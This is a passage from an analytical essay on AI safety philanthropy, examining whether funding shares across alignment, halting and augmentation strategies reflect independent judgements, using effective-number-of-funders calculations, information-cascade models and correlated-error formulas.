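Muldoon and Weisberg also question what the probabilities mean. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, had no chance of finding the real principles of chemical reactions, however promising their work looked. On this view, a figure such as 0.2 describes a bet a community is willing to make. The way funders divide their money would then show what they are betting on, and well-informed people can all make the same bad bet.

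Some strategies may also need a critical mass of people. Kitcher considers a second curve, on which a method's chance of success rises slowly at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. Here a method with a tenth of the workers it needs gets only about 3% of its potential chance of success. Nobody gains by switching to it alone, so prize-seekers can get stuck on the popular method even when everyone would do better if some of them moved. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

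A rich funder can do the same thing, as Coefficient Giving did when its $160 million grant to Resolution paid for an entire new organisation. Without a backer like that, a viable strategy could stay tiny indefinitely. Halting and augmentation may be viable strategies that lack such a backer, or funders may have looked at them and found them unpromising, and their shares would look the same either way.

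### Why a funder may leave a viable strategy alone

Funders also pass over good strategies because someone else is already funding them. If AI companies supply 60 of the expensive strategy's 80 units in the earlier 80–20 split, a philanthropist with the remaining 40 should give 20 to each strategy. If the companies supply all 80, the philanthropist's remaining 20 should all go to the cheap one. The best overall split is 80–20 in both cases, but someone who looked only at philanthropic grants would see an even split in the first case and nothing going to the expensive strategy in the second.

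The amount of additional money an organisation could use well, which grantmakers call its room for more funding, is usually more informative than the amount it has already received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes some of this information in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommends grants beyond what its funder, Jaan Tallinn, was paying for.

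Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) suggests that funders have not equalised marginal returns across the field, because new donors can still find bargains. The organisation says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that it believes are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The post was recruiting donors, so this estimate may be somewhat optimistic. Part of the advantage may also come from matching. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures, which would double the value of the outside dollar even if the work it funded were no better.

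Even so, the claim is hard to reconcile with an ideal allocation. In the worked example, if the next unit did five times as much good in the cheap strategy as in the expensive one, the cheap strategy would have about 12 units instead of the ideal 20.

One reason such gaps persist is that a donor's identity matters in politics. Coefficient Giving explains that groups working on European policy benefit from recognisably European funders, and right-of-centre groups from right-of-centre ones. A large grant from the wrong donor could make a policy group less persuasive, but it would rarely affect the accuracy of an interpretability experiment. A dominant funder therefore has reason to put more into technical research, and less into halting, the most political of the three strategies, than it would if the donor's identity didn't matter.

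Funders also care about the field's reputation. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. Manifund reports that in 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp did not facilitate some grants that its evaluators had recommended, and blamed problems with the process. As a result, the final list of grants no longer matched the evaluators' views of what would work.

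American law restricts political giving more directly. A private foundation has to pay an excise tax on any money it spends on lobbying, and the tax is so large that it generally works as a ban, according to the IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*. Foundations can still pay for discussion of broad social problems, as long as it doesn't address the merits of a specific bill, according to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*. A foundation could therefore pay for a public discussion of whether superintelligent AI would escape human control, but it would owe the tax if it paid for a campaign to pass Bernie Sanders's bill to ban such AI.

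Groups that lobby heavily usually register under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, while charities and research organisations use section 501(c)(3). *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that donors neglect the lobbying groups. By its count, federal lobbying by the AI industry cost more than $100 million in 2025, compared with $310,000 for the largest AI safety group registered under 501(c)(4). The gap has probably narrowed since, because Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), has raised far more than $310,000.

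Donors to these groups can still restrict how their money is used. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

However, the law can't explain all of halting's small share. *Stop donating to AI safety research* is another version of the same argument for advocacy, and its author notes in a reply to a reader that MIRI and PauseAI are 501(c)(3) organisations and can receive foundation money. Wealthy people can also give their own money to lobbying groups, though each dollar costs them more because they lose the tax deduction.

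Funders often can't find anyone to fund. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, including technology for verifying international AI treaties. A treaty to halt AI development would depend on verification, so low spending on it may reflect a shortage of founders as much as a judgement about treaties.

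Grantmakers can try to create the missing organisation by outlining a project, finding a founder and persuading that person to take the money. This takes much more staff time than assessing applications. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind now does this on a larger scale, with funding that can range from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Moving existing workers is also hard. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses training and recruitment because reallocating scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice. A machine-learning engineer can't become a treaty lawyer in a few months, so today's division of staff partly reflects what people decided to study years ago.

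A shortage of people can also limit the field's total spending. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model, estimates that if the money available rose 31-fold between 2025 and 2028, responsible spending would rise only about fourfold, to $0.92 billion a year. That figure already looks low beside Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026, even though many of those cover several years. A shortage of people could still plausibly limit spending, though. If it does, extra money goes wherever capable teams already exist, and most of those teams work on alignment.

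### When a share would be informative

Funding shares are most informative about viability when the options cost about the same and the same funder is free to pay for any of them. These conditions are more likely to hold within a strategy than between strategies. If a donor considers two interpretability teams of similar size and gives one three times as much as the other, the donor probably thinks that team's work is better. If a research laboratory gets three times as much as a treaty campaign, the difference could just reflect the price of computing.

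A refusal can be more informative than a small grant. In the worked example, an ideal funder should give the cheap strategy something unless its p is below about 0.3%. If a funder investigated a strategy properly, found a capable team with no other backer, faced no legal obstacle and still gave nothing, an outsider could conclude that the funder thought the strategy nearly hopeless. But outsiders usually see only that there is no grant, and can't tell whether anyone applied.

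Changes in funding over time are also useful, if costs and other people's spending stay roughly the same. A funder who cuts a grant after seeing two years of results has learned something about the work, whereas a cut made because a government took over the funding may not reflect anything the funder learned.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round on human self-enhancement and empowerment could be a small test of augmentation. If capable teams applied and the recommenders still left much of the $2–4 million unspent, that would be stronger evidence against the strategy than its tiny share of the field's money is.

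## How many independent judgements the money represents

Alignment's large share of the money would be strong evidence if hundreds of people had separately decided to back it, and much weaker evidence if one person had. Manifund's table lists thirteen funders, but Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the money that the number of funders overstates the number of independent judgements.

### An effective number of funders

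Economists who study market concentration have a standard way to deal with unequal sizes. They square each firm's share of the total, add up the squares, and divide one by the result. With s for each funder's share, this gives:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

For two equal funders, the result is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one of eleven funders gives 90% of the money and the others give 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

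This formula has a statistical justification. Suppose each funder independently estimates how promising a strategy is, and all the estimates are equally reliable. An average weighted by each funder's share of the money is then exactly as reliable as a simple average of that effective number of estimates.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566 million in the table, or 72%. The square of its share is 0.52, and the squares of the other funders' shares add up to 0.02, so the effective number was about 1.85. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%, which would raise the effective number to about 3.0.

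Most of that rise depends on two uncertain figures, the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation and the $200 million from Longview Philanthropy. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety and Longview only repeated its 2025 total, the effective number for 2026 would be about 2.1.

Separate organisations can also spend the same person's money. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies much of Coefficient Giving's budget, provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn also contributed to both rounds. But grouping these amounts by donor instead of by fund only lowers the 2026 figure from 3.0 to 2.9, because they are small next to Coefficient Giving's billion.

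The most important assumption is that Coefficient Giving counts as one judge, because the number of judgements the field's money represents depends mostly on how that organisation makes decisions. If it contained five equal and independent judges, the effective number for 2026 would be about 10. The effective number could never exceed 3.4 with Coefficient Giving as one judge, however many new donors shared the rest of the money.

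### Who decides at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has some internal variety, and its staff disagree about grants. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams and 232 grants in 2025 from the two relevant funds. Most of these teams cover particular themes, but one that Claire Zabel started last year plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

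But individual grantmakers have more power than they used to, because a typical grant needs only one other person's approval. Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations, and approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Two grantmakers recommended the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and two recommended the $68 million for Epoch AI. Together with the $160 million for Resolution, these grants come to more than $300 million, nearly a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

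Fast decisions can still be good ones, because the person who investigated a grant usually knows the most about it, and a long chain of approvals may add more delay than knowledge. But a colleague who approves a grant after reading the investigator's write-up adds much less independent judgement than a second person who investigates it from scratch.

Some of these grantmakers are also new to the field. Luke Muehlhauser wrote that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. Four people he hired at about that stage had all "moved tons of money" within 18 months. They may be very good at assessing proposals, but part of the case for trusting funders is that funders have watched the field for a long time.

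A shortage of staff can also affect how the money is allocated. $1 billion spread over 43 people is about $23 million each. A $20 million grant probably doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one, so a funder short of staff has a reason to prefer organisations that can absorb large sums. Technical research groups can, because they need expensive computing and highly paid machine-learning staff, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more of both. A small treaty campaign may need just as much of a grantmaker's attention for a fraction of the money. Alignment's share could therefore grow without anyone at Coefficient Giving becoming more optimistic about it.

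Grantmaking staff can recommend a grant, but the donor still has to agree to fund it. In 2024 Good Ventures left a few smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, because it wanted to concentrate on strategies that its leaders believed in and had enough time and energy to deal with. Of these two criteria, only belief might reflect a judgement about whether a strategy can work. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore that subject, so an outsider would have been wrong to treat the refusal as their opinion of it. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to that research, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

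In 2024, some people in the field believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund any work on intelligence enhancement, though this was a guess from outside the organization. If they were right, one donor's preferences could explain much of augmentation's tiny share of the funding.

New donors wouldn't necessarily be freer of such restrictions. In November 2024 Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders that his organisation advised. He also warned outsiders against reading too much into Open Philanthropy's decisions, because a rejection didn't reveal the reason for it and most guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the staff thought that the work was good but that someone else should fund it. Because they were unsure which AI risks were most serious and what would reduce them, they had put most of the AI money into basic research and developing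 talent instead of advocacy for specific measures. A good deal of the money in those years was therefore a response to uncertainty about strategy, and shouldn't count as a vote for alignment.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, originally named Sequent, is its largest ever in AI safety. The base is $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Resolution plans to pay well above academic and nonprofit salaries, though it won't match the equity that frontier labs offer. It will also buy computing for AI systems that help with theory and for experiments that don't involve large training runs. Its argument for acting now is that the best AI models have recently become able to make real progress on theoretical questions. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient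 Giving is the only funder for now.

The grant is nearly as large as Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety portfolio in 2024. The other funders in Manifund's table together gave about $157 million in 2025, slightly less than this grant.

The grant also greatly affects the comparison between strategies. The narrow counts for 2026 were about $300 million for alignment and $8 million for halting. Without Resolution, alignment would have about $140 million, and its lead would fall from nearly 40 times to less than 20. If the same $160 million had gone to a halting organisation instead, halting would have had $168 million and come first. Alignment would still have led easily on the wide counts, and probably no halting group could have used that much money. But it is odd to treat a ranking as the field's collective opinion when a single grant could reverse it.

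A grant this large probably got more scrutiny than a typical one, but people who read the same proposal and discuss it with each other don't judge it independently. The conditional $52 million brings in some outside opinion, since Resolution will get less of it if good researchers turn down its job offers. Resolution also hopes to raise money from a mix of funders after it has shown that its partly automated research works, and those funders will have results to look at.

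Resolution will pass on a little of the $108 million as grants to other alignment researchers and for shared infrastructure. A database might then list Resolution as a new funder, although the money comes from Coefficient Giving. The number of listed funders would go up even though no one else had decided to put new money into alignment.

### A dispute over the funder's influence

A dominant funder may also affect work it doesn't pay for. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued this in an exchange with Muehlhauser in November 2024. Habryka was not neutral, because Open Philanthropy had cut funding for some of his organisation's programmes, but his argument doesn't depend on those cuts.

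Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. When Good Ventures didn't want to fund something, the staff could recommend it to other donors, but he thought most of these projects never got the money. He also expected the staff's cost-effectiveness estimates to be least accurate on subjects where Good Ventures had strong views about its reputation. Grantmakers need to stay aligned with the donor they rely on, which is hard to do while disagreeing with that donor for years.

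Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to work on catastrophic risks. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently dropped. The other donors were clearly making their own decisions, since they rejected most of the recommendations they received.

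Other donors supplied about 15% of the organisation's funds in 2024. Both this figure and Habryka's lower one could be roughly right, because he counted only money that Open Philanthropy had caused people to give. He discussed one project that would receive about $20 million a year from other donors, and gave Open Philanthropy credit for half of that, or $10 million. Since Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year, he estimated that other donors would reach 5% only if there were three such projects every year.

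Neither figure is enough to determine how many independent judgements the money represents. A donor who chooses from a list that Coefficient Giving recommends can turn down a bad grant, but won't find a good one that the staff never considered. Such a donor adds some independent judgement, but less than a funder who searches for grants independently.

Habryka also doubted Muehlhauser's view that right-of-centre AI policy lacked good proposals rather than money. He replied that Open Philanthropy didn't meet most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. If founders avoid subjects they expect the biggest funder to dislike, the funder will see few proposals on those subjects and may conclude that little is worth funding. Neither had data on this, but the effect is at least plausible, because staff at some grantee organisations ask in strategy meetings what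 Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

Many grantees have good reason to care what their main funder thinks. Epoch AI's *Funders* names nine donors, but Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed donations, and none of the other eight has given more than $650,000. Weighted by amount given, the effective number of donors is 1.1. If Coefficient Giving lost interest, Epoch AI would need to find a much larger donor than any of the other eight or become a much smaller organisation.

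Coefficient Giving agrees this is a problem. In 2025 it wrote that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. Its example was the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which was already supporting technical safety research when Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) was slow to expand there.

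### Different evaluators, different grants

Giving the same applications to different evaluators could show how much funding decisions depend on who makes them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes close to doing this. It divided the twelve recommenders of its main 2026 round into three tracks, but recommenders in every track can evaluate every eligible application. According to the Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), recommenders in two of the tracks focus on special concerns. The Freedom Track is about avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is about using AI to empower disempowered people.

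The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in advance how much each track would distribute. The results, which Manifund reports, were very different.

| Track | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4M | $31.2M |
| Main | 6 | $10–20M | $13.5M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4M | $8.0M |
| Simulated recommender | average of the others | no estimate | $10.4M |

Three people therefore accounted for almost half of the $63 million, or about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track recommender.

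A track's total depends partly on the donors. Each of the fund's donors specifies how valuable it would be to defer to each recommender, and can make final adjustments. So perhaps Tallinn and Moskovitz particularly trusted the Freedom recommenders, or perhaps those recommenders saw more value in large grants. The published totals don't show which explanation is right.

Moskovitz's arrival can't be the whole explanation, because the Freedom Track also exceeded its estimate in 2025, when Tallinn was the only donor. Recommendations that year totalled $14 million, against an expected $2–4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that recommenders often crossed track boundaries, and applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. The track's total is therefore a better guide to what three people liked than to how much good work there was on freedom.

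The 2025 results also show each track's recommendation for each organisation. MIRI, the clearest example of a halting organisation, got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. Lightcone Infrastructure got $1,245,000 from the Main Track and only $26,000 from the Freedom Track. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that MIRI's funding depended almost entirely on who the three Freedom Track recommenders were.

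The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Once one recommender has funded MIRI, the others have less reason to. Some Main Track recommenders may have liked MIRI but seen that it already had enough money. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead MIRI and presumably couldn't recommend money for it. There was also agreement on Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. It got $477,000 from the Main Track and $441,000 from the Freedom Track.

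If the recommenders within each track had equal influence in 2026, the effective number of recommenders was about 8.4. The number of independent judgements is lower, because recommenders discuss applications and revise their scores. But the round probably still involved more independent judgements than the Resolution grant, which was two and a half times as large.

Other people can then change the list. Survival and Flourishing Corp can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how the company asked nine outside organisations about 30–35 proposed grants. The panel's opinions weren't binding, although the company at first mistakenly told evaluators that the panel could veto grants. The company had invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding before,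 so their views may not have been very independent of its own. In October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation to fund one researcher because it objected to his public statements, which had no bearing on whether his research would succeed.

The fund changes its recommenders every round and tells applicants that new ones may have different opinions. A strategy's share in one round therefore depends partly on luck, so an average over several rounds would be better evidence.

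Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, will provide another comparison. Its fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour halting, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, so halting and augmentation should at least get a sympathetic hearing. But Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, another evaluator, were also recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Because the two funds share donors and evaluators, they shouldn't count as two fully separate opinions.

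### Would more large funders help?

The obvious remedy for one funder's blind spots is another funder of similar size. Two separate organisations could decide a close case differently, and a group that one of them rejected could apply to the other. A grantee could also survive losing its main funder. For these purposes, two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big.

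The change would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from existing ones and make worse grants at first. If it hired only people from the same circles, its staff might also hold the same opinions.

A more serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs to convince only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 50% chance of backing a good one, and that they decide independently. With five funders, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Requiring two funders to agree gives a much better result:

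| Arrangement | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 50% |
| Five funders, each free to act alone | 41% | 97% |
| Five funders, two must agree | 8% | 81% |

These percentages are invented, but they show that the curse is mainly an argument against acting alone. Five funders who require a second backer make fewer harmful grants and more good ones than a single funder. In practice, funders could get some of this benefit by discussing risky grants before making them. They would have to form their opinions before talking, or they would lose much of the independence that makes their judgements useful.

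The curse matters more for some strategies than for others. A failed interpretability experiment mostly wastes money, while a badly run political campaign could turn legislators against the whole subject. A cautious funder might therefore refuse to support a campaign to halt AI development because it feared the damage from a bad one, even if it thought a good one could succeed.

The same numbers apply to a lack of funding. Someone who starts out thinking that a project is equally likely to be good or harmful should lower the chance that it is good to 36% if one funder rejects it, and to 5% if five independent funders all do. In 2025, the effective number of funders in AI safety was less than two. So even if we treat the small shares of funding for halting and augmentation as refusals, they are much closer to one rejection than to five.

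## Whether funders and researchers follow one another

Weighted by size, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.85 equally sized funders in 2025 and may have about 3 in 2026. Both figures assume that each funder decides independently. If smaller funders copy bigger ones, the money reflects even fewer independent judgements. Researchers can also copy each other when they choose what to work on. Two papers from 1992 show how rational people can copy one another into a bad choice even though most of them have evidence against it.

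### How a cascade starts

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private clue. Ninety-nine of the clues favour B, but the person whose clue favours A happens to arrive first and goes into A.

The next person works out the clue from this choice. It cancels her own clue, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A. She would have gone there whichever clue she had, so the person behind her learns nothing from her choice and reasons in the same way. All 100 people end up at A, although their clues together make it practically certain that B is better. Each chose sensibly, but those who followed the crowd did not reveal their clues to the people behind them.

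Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, work out how often this goes wrong. In an informational cascade, the best choice for each person is the same whatever their private evidence is. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be right, that each person's evidence points to the right one 70% of the time, and that anyone who can't decide flips a coin. Anna chooses first and follows her evidence. Ben can infer Anna's evidence from her choice. If his evidence agrees with hers, he chooses the same option, and if it doesn't, he flips a coin. Then it is Chloe's turn:

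- If Anna and Ben chose differently, their evidence cancels out. Chloe follows her own evidence, as Anna did, and the process starts again.
- If Anna and Ben both chose A, there is a 75% chance that A is right. Evidence for B would only lower this to 57%, so Chloe chooses A whatever her evidence is. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same.

The 75% is the chance that Anna and Ben are right when they agree. They are both right if they both have good evidence (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or if only Anna does and Ben's coin lands her way (0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.105), which adds up to 0.595. The same calculation for both being wrong gives 0.195, and 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) is about 0.75. A cascade has a 79% chance of starting with Chloe, and the chance that none has started after ten people is about 1 in 2,500.

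A long cascade is therefore right about 75% of the time, barely better than one person's 70%, and adding more people doesn't make it more accurate. If 13 people decide separately and then vote, the majority is right about 94% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives 93.8% for a panel of 14 that settles ties at random, and a panel of 13 is equally accurate.

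The difference is much bigger when everyone agrees. If 13 people choose in turn, they are about 3 times as likely to all pick an option when it is right as when it is wrong, compared with about 61,000 times as likely if they choose separately.

A well-informed leader can make a group's decisions worse. If Anna's evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Ben should ignore his own evidence and copy her, and the whole line then relies on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone after Ben would be better off if Anna's evidence were slightly less reliable than his, because he would then use his own. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate for Anna's role. It has far more grantmaking staff than most other funders, so a small funder could reasonably copy it even if this is bad for the field.

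People also behave this way outside economic models. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe field experiments in which financial professionals in Chicago followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own evidence. They also cite research on patients who refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. Refusals could spread among grantmakers too, so if funders know who has already turned an applicant down, five rejections may carry little more information than one.

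### How well the model fits AI safety

People in the model can only choose A or B, but a funder also chooses an amount, which reveals more. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a result that people's behaviour generally converges on the right action when they can choose anything on a continuous scale. Choosing what to research is more like choosing a restaurant, because most researchers can only work on one or two things at a time, so they are probably more prone to cascades than funders are. Banerjee cites academics who choose a "hot" topic as an example of people influenced by what others are doing.

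In the model, an option is worth the same however many people choose it, but real funders face diminishing returns, so they have a reason to fund work that others haven't. If they still crowd together, something must outweigh that reason. It could be copying, but it could also be strong evidence or the practical advantages of sharing a grantee.

Grantmakers also talk to each other and sometimes publish their reasoning. People who can see each other's evidence, and not only each other's choices, eventually settle on the right option. Even a little public evidence helps. In one calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, and a line of 1,000 people ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. If the group also sees an average of one public clue over those 1,000 turns, and that clue is as reliable as one person's evidence, the figure rises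 to 86%. With ten clues it rises to 98%.

Published experiments can provide clues like these about alignment methods. A campaign for a treaty produces fewer results that anyone can check before the treaty exists, so a mistaken consensus about halting could last longer.

### How much correlated judgements count for

Funders can make the same mistakes without copying each other, for example because they read the same papers. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n judges are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, the effective number of judges is:

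n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Kish (1965). With 13 judges and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 13/7, or about 1.9 effective votes. Adding judges hardly raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The formula also works for funders of unequal size if n is the effective number from the previous section.

| Correlation between errors | 13 equal judges count as | 2026's 3.0 effective funders count as |
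|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Kohli had nine AI models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found a correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The nine models therefore counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Judges from separate organisations can therefore make very similar mistakes, though this result doesn't measure the correlation for funders.

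Kohli could measure errors because 100 people had labelled each item, which gave a standard to compare the models with. Funders' errors are much harder to measure because nobody knows yet which AI safety strategies will work. Measuring how often funders agree can't replace measuring their errors, since two excellent judges will usually agree by both being right.

Funders who rely on the same evidence are not independent judges, even when that evidence is good. Suppose ten funders back a team because they all read about the same excellent experiment. They haven't followed each other, but their ten grants still depend on one experiment, and if it was flawed, they are all wrong. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Unlike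 funders in a cascade, these funders have looked at the evidence themselves, and it may be very good.

### Links between funders

Many people have worked with more than one AI safety funder. Manifund reports that JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is also on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. That programme's former leader, Michael Belinsky, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, both evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the writer Scott Alexander, another Lightcone Commons evaluator, as a recommender.

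This gives funders plenty of chances to copy each other, but doesn't show that they do.

Some funding arrangements make one team's judgement look like many people's. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* invited the public to give to a fund whose grants Longview's staff chose, so the 2,000 donors' gifts mostly reflected trust in one team. Longview is now closing that fund. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. That figure covers all its causes, but if the same is happening in AI safety, the number of donors could grow much faster than the number of people investigating grants.

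Grantees present having several backers as a good sign. FAR.AI described its support from five main funders as a "strong vote of confidence" in its research. The research group Forethought tells donors in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated and endorsed it. Those endorsements are closer to one judgement than two if either funder relied heavily on the other's investigation instead of reaching its own conclusion independently.

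Matching grants have mixed effects. Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if other funders matched it. Someone might then give partly to unlock Tallinn's money, which would make the gift weaker evidence of what that donor thought of the fund. But the condition also works as a check, because Tallinn's money depends on other people deciding to support the fund.

The order in which funders see a project could matter too. BlueDot Impact offers to introduce its seed grantees to bigger funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applicants can guarantee a place in a main round by first winning a smaller, faster grant from one of about 40 people with their own budgets. More than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants, so having one can't impress the fund's recommenders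 much. The bigger effect is probably on projects without one, because the recommenders rarely consider them.

The same fund also does something to resist herding. An abstract of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes a process that favoured projects at least one recommender was excited about over ones they all agreed on. The fund's 2025 recommenders disagreed about MIRI. Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating unusually low disagreement as a possible sign of dependence, after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability. For example, thirteen independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous only about 1% of the time. The fund doesn't seem to have too little disagreement.

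Direct evidence of deference is mostly anecdotal. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that smaller organisations usually follow the assessments of dominant funders. But Lewars offers no data for this, covers several causes besides AI safety, and declares a conflict of interest from advising donors and running a fund. A survey could test the claim by asking grantmakers which recent grants they would have made if no other funder had been interested.

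Funders share so many advisers and sources of information that their errors are very likely correlated. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 seems plausible, but this is a guess. A correlation in that range would reduce the effective number of funders for 2026 from 3.0 to between 1.5 and 1.9.

### Mentors and jobs

Researchers have practical reasons to follow one another. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established research agendas. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they had little room for hiring mistakes. Candidates stood out most if they had worked directly with someone the organisation trusted or had that person's strong endorsement. Fellowships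 give junior people a chance to earn such an endorsement.

New researchers benefit from choosing an agenda that already has respected mentors, whether or not it is the most promising. Some of them later become mentors and train others in the same agenda. Suppose a field has ten mentors, nine in one agenda and one in another, and each mentor trains one new mentor a year. After three years, the larger agenda has 72 mentors and the smaller one has 8. Only the original ten chose between the agendas, though an outsider might think the 9-to-1 split reflects the opinions of all 80.

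Real researchers change topics, so this exaggerates the effect, but the effect could still explain part of alignment's lead in staff. Someone who wants to work on interpretability can apply to programmes with experienced mentors and then to organisations that are hiring. Augmentation has far fewer of both, so someone would need to be much more convinced of that strategy to choose it.

The MATS interviews are useful evidence of how hiring works, but they don't show how many researchers would have chosen differently if the jobs had been elsewhere. MATS describes the results as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and few of the interviews were about governance. The pressure may also weaken, because most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments.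 MATS thinks that training people to set new agendas may do more good than training more people for existing ones.

Shared hiring systems could make employers more or less likely to follow one another. Kairos (2026), an organisation that recruits and trains people for AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and is building a database of promising candidates for the whole field. The database could help an unusual candidate find an unusual employer. But if every employer sees the same early evaluation of a candidate, one mentor's mistake could affect all of that candidate's applications, as with the refused kidneys.

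Researchers and grantmakers can also defer to each other's beliefs, as Luke Muehlhauser does when he tempers his pessimism about superintelligence with other people's opinions. That may well make his view more accurate. But if a hundred researchers adjust their views like this before answering a survey, they will seem to agree far more than if each had relied on their own judgement. Asking for their first-hand judgements would be a better way to count independent opinions.

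### How to tell copying from shared evidence

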